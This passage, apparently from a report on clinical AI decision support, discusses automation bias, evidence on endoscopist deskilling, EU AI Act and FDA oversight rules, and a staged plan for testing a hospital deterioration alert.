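Analysing those patients separately may not help. If one patient in 1,000 takes the drug, each group in the trial has 30 of them. If the tool doubled their risk of death from 10% to 20%, the researchers would expect 3 deaths in the group without the tool and 6 in the group with it. They would have less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if they knew which drug to look at. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help either, because it works only if someone can recognise failures when they occur.

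MASAI has the same limitation. If radiologists had overlooked ten cancers they would have caught alone because the software didn't flag them, the overall result would not have shown it, since radiologists found about 74 more cancers with AI across the trial. Detecting that harm would take a test like the Nottingham team's, which looked at cancers the software missed and found that readers caught fewer of them with its help than without it. That laboratory finding is compatible with MASAI's good result.

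Trial results are also averages over time. Tao and colleagues recruited their patients in less than three months, when PreA was new to the doctors. In a longer trial, monthly results would show whether doctors were relying more on the AI, which a single average can't show.

### Does unaided skill fade?

Clinicians who work with an AI for long enough might get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. According to Sánchez, they compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced polyp-detecting software. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

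Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but anything else that changed between the two periods could, because the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences. The season or workload may also have contributed.

Even if the software was the cause, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They were still using it for other patients at the time. An endoscopist who expects a box to appear around each polyp may search less actively when the software is off, and recover once she gets used to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had such software, which fits this explanation.

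A Norwegian trial tested what happens after endoscopists lose access to AI software. Seven less experienced endoscopists and six experienced ones did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
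| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Most of the gain that the less experienced group seems to have kept comes from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of the group's seven members, all with below-average detection rates, did few in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference between the first and last phases almost vanished. The experienced group barely changed, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

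This is only weak evidence against the Polish result. The interval for the experienced endoscopists is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian team also counted polyps of at least 5 mm, with sizes judged by eye, while the Polish team counted adenomas. If endoscopists first get worse at spotting the smallest growths, the Norwegian count would not show it. The software also hadn't helped the experienced endoscopists, so they may not have come to rely on it, in which case removing it would have little effect on their detection.

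Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which adenoma detection without AI held steady over three years. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed much the same. But people improve with three years of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The same could be true of the Norwegian trial, especially for its less experienced group, whose last phase came on average well over a year after the first.

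The Polish finding therefore remains a plausible warning that nobody has properly confirmed or refuted. It is even weaker evidence about skills such as diagnosis from a patient's history, which these studies didn't test.

### What repeated unaided testing would show

To separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice, researchers need two groups of clinicians, with only one using the AI, and have to test both without it at the start and at intervals afterwards. The effect on skill is then the difference between the two changes:

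$$\text{effect}=(\text{change in AI group})-(\text{change in comparison group})$$

Invented scores for two groups of trainees show why the second group is necessary:

| Unaided score | At the start | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees who use AI | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Trainees who don't | 70% | 80% | +10 |

Trainees in the first group improved while using AI, but by 6 points less than they would have without it. A study of that group alone would show only the improvement. Learning less may be a bigger danger for trainees than forgetting, and no test at a single moment can detect it.

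Repeated tests would also show whether clinicians have lost skill or only become less careful. If they do badly without AI during the months when they normally have it, but recover within a few weeks of giving it up, they had probably only become less careful. A hospital could deal with that by warning them when the software is down. If they don't recover, they need retraining, and the hospital needs to know that before it relies on them during a long outage.

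Testing clinicians without the AI doesn't measure the important skill of noticing when the AI is wrong. An endoscopist might find polyps well alone but stop looking carefully when the software is on. The repeated tests should therefore include some cases where the tool is on and gives wrong advice, as well as cases without the tool.

A study with a comparison group would need about 6,800 colonoscopies, 1,700 in each group in each period, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. It would need more if the change varied much between endoscopists. Testing endoscopists on recorded procedures would cost less and let them all judge the same polyps, but they would know they were being tested and might concentrate harder than they do at work.

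Testing on real patients carries a different risk, because some of them must go without the AI. If the Norwegian figures are right, for every 100 colonoscopies that less experienced endoscopists do without it, about eight fewer patients will have a polyp of that size found. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having a second endoscopist watch the unaided procedures, or by running the software out of the endoscopist's sight and alerting her before the procedure ends if she has missed something.

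## A staged test plan, and what regulators ask for

Regulators in the EU and the US expect developers to think about how clinicians will use an AI tool. But neither the EU's article on human oversight nor the US guidance on decision support requires anyone to measure how clinicians perform when the tool is wrong. A hospital that wants this measured has to test it itself or make the developer do so.

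### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, these systems include software that is itself a medical device and that an outside body must assess. A hospital deterioration alert, which warns staff that a patient may soon need emergency care, would probably qualify as high-risk.

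The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

A developer could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual and providing an hour of training, but that would be weak protection. In Qazi and colleagues' study, physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

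The article can arguably be read more strictly. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a developer probably couldn't show this without watching them try. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers compliance tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether nurses override an alert when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that they are able to. The Act's article on risk management requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, but it doesn't specify that these must include clinicians' performance.

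Medical devices don't have to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period in the Act. This grace period may exempt an alert already on the market until its developer significantly changes the design.

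Article 14 might never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the EU's device rules the main framework for them, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that devices would stay within the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later reinstate some.

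### What the FDA recommends

According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), US law has exempted decision-support software from medical device regulation since 2016 if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation. The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything. Its examples of software it would regulate as a device include one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours and another that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can act immediately. A deterioration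 alert is therefore almost certainly a device.

For software that could be exempt, the FDA recommends a plain-language explanation of how the algorithm works, what data it relied on and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or corrupted data. This information gives clinicians a way to catch errors, but no one has to test whether they do. In the Ohio State nursing study, highlighting data that contradicted a misleading prediction made no significant difference.

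The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors comes closer. It recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and watch at least 15 people from each group of users perform them in simulated use. Responding to a wrong alert could count as a critical task, but the guidance doesn't specifically ask manufacturers to show users wrong AI output. These tests are meant to find design faults and are too small to measure how often people fail. If 15 nurses all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

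Both documents make nonbinding recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), so developers now have less official advice about what clinical evidence to collect.

### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for researchers who report early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in live care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022, with 17 items specific to AI. Researchers should report how often users agreed with the AI and why they departed from its recommendations, what errors the tool and its users made, how users' performance changed with practice, and whether anyone modified the tool during the study.

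The DECIDE-AI checklist covers most of what a reader would want to know about how clinicians respond to wrong advice, provided that the study contains some. It doesn't require researchers to include cases where the AI is wrong, or a comparison without AI. A study in which the tool made only three mistakes could follow the checklist perfectly and still provide almost no evidence about how clinicians handle them.

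### A plan for a deterioration alert

The following plan combines methods from the literature. No regulator or professional body has adopted it, nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are examples that a hospital would have to replace with its own.

| Stage | Question | Who takes part | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool alone | How often does the alert fail here, and for which patients? | No clinicians | Whether the tool is worth clinicians' time |
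| 2. Chosen cases | What do clinicians do when the alert is right, wrong or silent? | 40 nurses and doctors who would receive it | Whether to change the display or limit its use |
| 3. Simulated shift | Do busy teams notice the alert's errors and recover? | 20 teams of two nurses and a doctor | Who gets the alert, and which routine checks must continue |
| 4. Monitored introduction | Do patients do better, and has a harm appeared that the tests missed? | Patients and staff on wards that start in random order | Whether to expand, restrict or withdraw the alert |

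In Stage 1, the hospital runs the alert on stored records and then for a few weeks on live data, with the output hidden from staff. The live run is needed because a tool tested on stored records may use a lab result before anyone on the ward would have had it. The hospital measures sensitivity, false alarms per shift, and how long the warning came before staff called for help. With 300 emergencies, it could estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within 5 percentage points. The hospital should stop here if the alert finds no more emergencies than the existing vital-sign score would with the same number of alerts, or if most warnings come after staff have already acted.

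Stage 2 is a version of joint activity testing. Each participant judges 24 past cases: six emergencies that the alert caught, six that it missed, six false alarms, and six stable patients who correctly triggered no alert. For each case, a random half of the participants have the tool and the rest don't. They choose whether to wait, go to the bedside or call for help, because an action is easier to interpret than a rating of concern. This gives 120 judgements with the tool and 120 without for each kind of case, enough to detect a change of about 18 percentage points if the judgements are independent. The hospital decides beforehand how to weigh losses against gains, and stops if the losses are greater.

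### Could a calculation replace Stage 2?

Hiroyuki Tajima's nursing model, in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimates errors without testing anyone. One version uses the tool's accuracy *A*, the share of decisions in which clinicians follow it (*R*), and their accuracy when they decide for themselves (*p*<sub>C</sub>):

$$\text{error}=R\,(1-A)+(1-R)\,(1-p_C)$$

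The first part is wrong advice that clinicians follow. The second is mistakes they make when they don't follow the tool.

In the invented test of 200 cases, the tool was 90% accurate, unaided clinicians were 75% accurate, and clinicians' final decisions with the tool matched its advice in 183 cases, so *R* is 0.915. The model predicts errors in 11.3% of cases, but the clinicians got 27 wrong, or 13.5%. The prediction is too low because the model assumes that clinicians who reject the advice are right as often as unaided clinicians. In this example, they rejected it 17 times and were wrong in 12 of those cases.

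The model has little basis in nursing so far. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from nine data points, taken from experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates. The effects of experience and task difficulty come from theory. The model's best-known threshold is that inexperienced nurses doing complex work need a tool at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. This threshold comes from a simpler version of the model, which assumes that nurses are never wrong when they reject the tool's advice. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative. They may help a hospital decide which nurses and tasks to test first, but they can't show how its nurses will respond to a wrong alert.

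### Simulating a shift

In Stage 3, each team works two simulated two-hour shifts, one with the alert and one without, with different patients in each. The alert correctly flags one patient, raises a false alarm about another, and rates a third as low risk while that patient's vital signs slowly get worse. The shift without the alert includes the same kinds of patient. Testers measure how long the team takes to recognise each emergency, what other work they interrupt, and whether they change their minds as new readings contradict the alert.

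In simulations, staff have to play the patients or operate mannequins, which is expensive. In *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, a conceptual paper from a 2025 AAAI symposium, Kadem and Al-Khazraji propose simulated hospitals in which AI agents play these parts. The idea is most convincing for patients and for colleagues on the phone, and the Madrid copilot study has already used AI patients with real doctors. They also suggest that agents play the clinicians, to help developers find problems early. That might expose a badly timed alert, but an AI's response to wrong advice is poor evidence of how a tired nurse would respond. The paper presents no results from a simulated ward, and its worked example is medicine in space.

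They also propose tracking clinicians' pupils for signs of overload or inattention, and having the tool disengage if a clinician seems to be accepting its output blindly. This could be dangerous on a ward, because an alert that switched off when a nurse was exhausted would do so when her patients most needed it. Pupils also respond to light, so the readings could be misleading.

MDEF-AI, Karraz and Shahin's framework, is more useful for deciding what to measure. They suggest that a low sepsis score may lead staff to recheck vital signs less often. Testers can count these checks for patients rated low risk and for similar patients in the shift without the tool. Karraz and Shahin argue that making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's can't prevent this kind of error, because no alert appears to prompt them. This seems too pessimistic for a hospital ward, where nurses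 can check every patient at fixed times whatever the score. The framework draws on 52 publications, but it is still conceptual and no one has validated it.

A reasonable stopping rule for Stage 3 would be to redesign the alert and repeat the simulation if two teams miss the same emergency for the same reason, or if teams take on average ten minutes longer to recognise an emergency the tool missed than a similar one when working without the tool. Passing doesn't prove much about rare failures, because even if all 20 teams succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

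### Introducing the alert to real wards

In stage 4, a few randomly chosen wards get the alert first, and the others follow in random order. All wards keep their existing vital-sign checks. One hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect a change in deaths, so the main measure could be the share of emergencies that got a late response, such as a call for help more than 30 minutes after the first clear signs. Reviewers should judge whether a response was late without knowing whether the ward had the alert.

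Suppose 20% of emergencies got a late response before the alert was introduced. The hospital could pause the alert if at least 16 of the first 50 emergencies with the alert get a late response. If the true rate were still 20%, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The rule would detect a doubling to 40% about nine times out of ten, but a rise to 30% less than half the time. An obvious fault, such as the alert reading another patient's data, should lead to an immediate pause whatever the count.

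That count will miss subtler changes in how clinicians think, for which Angioni and Di Bello propose a surveillance system. In their example, a doctor is considering a heart problem in a patient with unusual chest pain and indigestion, but delays the ECG after the AI's output focuses on reflux and anxiety. They would grade such events from I, a distortion that the clinician quickly corrects, to IV, in which a whole team has come to depend on the tool. They would also review high-risk cases in which clinicians followed the AI. Following it is safe when the AI is right and the clinician has thought the case through, but it may also reflect too much trust or a habit of not checking.

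Angioni and Di Bello's most practical idea is to have the software ask for the clinician's own judgement before it shows the AI's, in a random sample of cases and in some high-risk ones. Clinicians can skip this brief question, and it must never delay urgent care. A ward shouldn't hold back an alert for this, but for one in every 50 routine scores, nurses could rate their own concern before seeing the score. With 10,000 views a month, this would produce up to 200 comparisons, and the hospital could see whether nurses' own ratings were getting worse over time. Answering might also make nurses look more carefully than usual. Angioni and Di Bello acknowledge that their indicators aren't validated standards.

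### How much loss is acceptable?

The results of the first two stages can be combined to estimate what the alert would do to 1,000 hospital stays. Stage 1 shows how many emergencies the alert catches and misses, and Stage 2 shows how each changes what clinicians do. These numbers are invented:

| | Emergencies | Recognised in time without the alert | Recognised in time with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
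| Alert gives a warning | 35 | 23 | 30 | +7 |
| Alert stays silent | 15 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 34 | +4 |

The alert helps seven patients and harms three. Let *k* be the number of patients it has to help to make up for each one it harms:

$$\text{net benefit}=7-3k$$

The hospital should accept the alert if *k* is below about 2.3 and reject it if *k* is higher, leaving aside the burden of false alarms.

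The case for setting *k* at 1 is that a late response is equally bad for any patient. A patient who didn't know whether the alert would catch or miss her emergency would want the hospital to use it. The case for a higher number is that the hospital would be causing the three harms by choice, and they may all fall on one kind of patient. If all three patients were taking drugs that keep the heart rate down, others like them could fairly object to an alert that helps other people at their expense.

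Reducing the loss is usually better than arguing about *k*. The hospital could keep frequent checks for patients on those drugs, or stop showing those patients' scores. It would have to test hiding the scores, because some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient was fine.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 40 participants, the net gain of four patients has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8, even if every judgement is independent. A hospital should therefore decide before Stage 2 what value of *k* it will use and whether the lower end of the interval also has to pass. If it chooses *k* after seeing the results, it can pick a value that justifies either decision.

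### When an update means testing again

An update can make a tool more accurate on average and still catch clinicians out. Suppose the old version was wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the new one is wrong on 80. It may have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. Nurses who had learned the old version's weaknesses would have no reason to expect the new errors. Testers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and repeat only the stages that the change affects:

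| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A repair that leaves every output on the stored cases the same | The stored-case part of Stage 1 |
| A new version of the model | Stage 1, then Stage 2 on cases where the output changed |
| The threshold, wording or display | Stage 2, and a recount of alerts per shift |
| Who gets the alert, or when | Stage 3 |
| The hospital or type of ward | Stage 1 on local records, then Stage 4 |

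The FDA lets developers get advance approval for specified updates and for how they will test them. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". These rules bind the developer, so a hospital may not learn that its alert has changed unless its contract requires notice. The contract should also give the hospital a test copy of each new version before staff see it.

### Who should run the tests and pay for them

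The developer should pay for most of Stages 1 and 2, since it profits from the tool and the same results are useful to many hospitals. But it shouldn't choose the cases or control publication, because it could adjust the tool to do well on cases it knew in advance and withhold results it didn't like. An independent group, such as a university laboratory, could hold the cases and report every result.

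The hospital has to run Stages 3 and 4, because they depend on its staffing and routines. EU law might not divide responsibility this way. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* says the Act divides responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between developers and the organisations that use their tools. Kadem and Al-Khazraji criticise the Act for relying on self-assessment. That criticism is weaker for medical devices, which count as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess them, but that body can only examine evidence that somebody has collected.

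Stages 2 and 3 take a moderate amount of clinicians' time. At five minutes a case, Stage 2 takes about 80 hours and Stage 3 takes about 240, not counting the time of the people who run the simulation. For comparison, if each alert took three minutes to answer, clinicians at a hospital with 30,000 stays a year would spend about 270 hours a year answering alerts as frequent as the Epic Sepsis Model's.

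Small hospitals could share the first two stages and a library of test cases. Each EU member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A sandbox is a supervised setting for developing and testing AI, and it could host these shared tests, but only if its operators bring in nurses as well as software.
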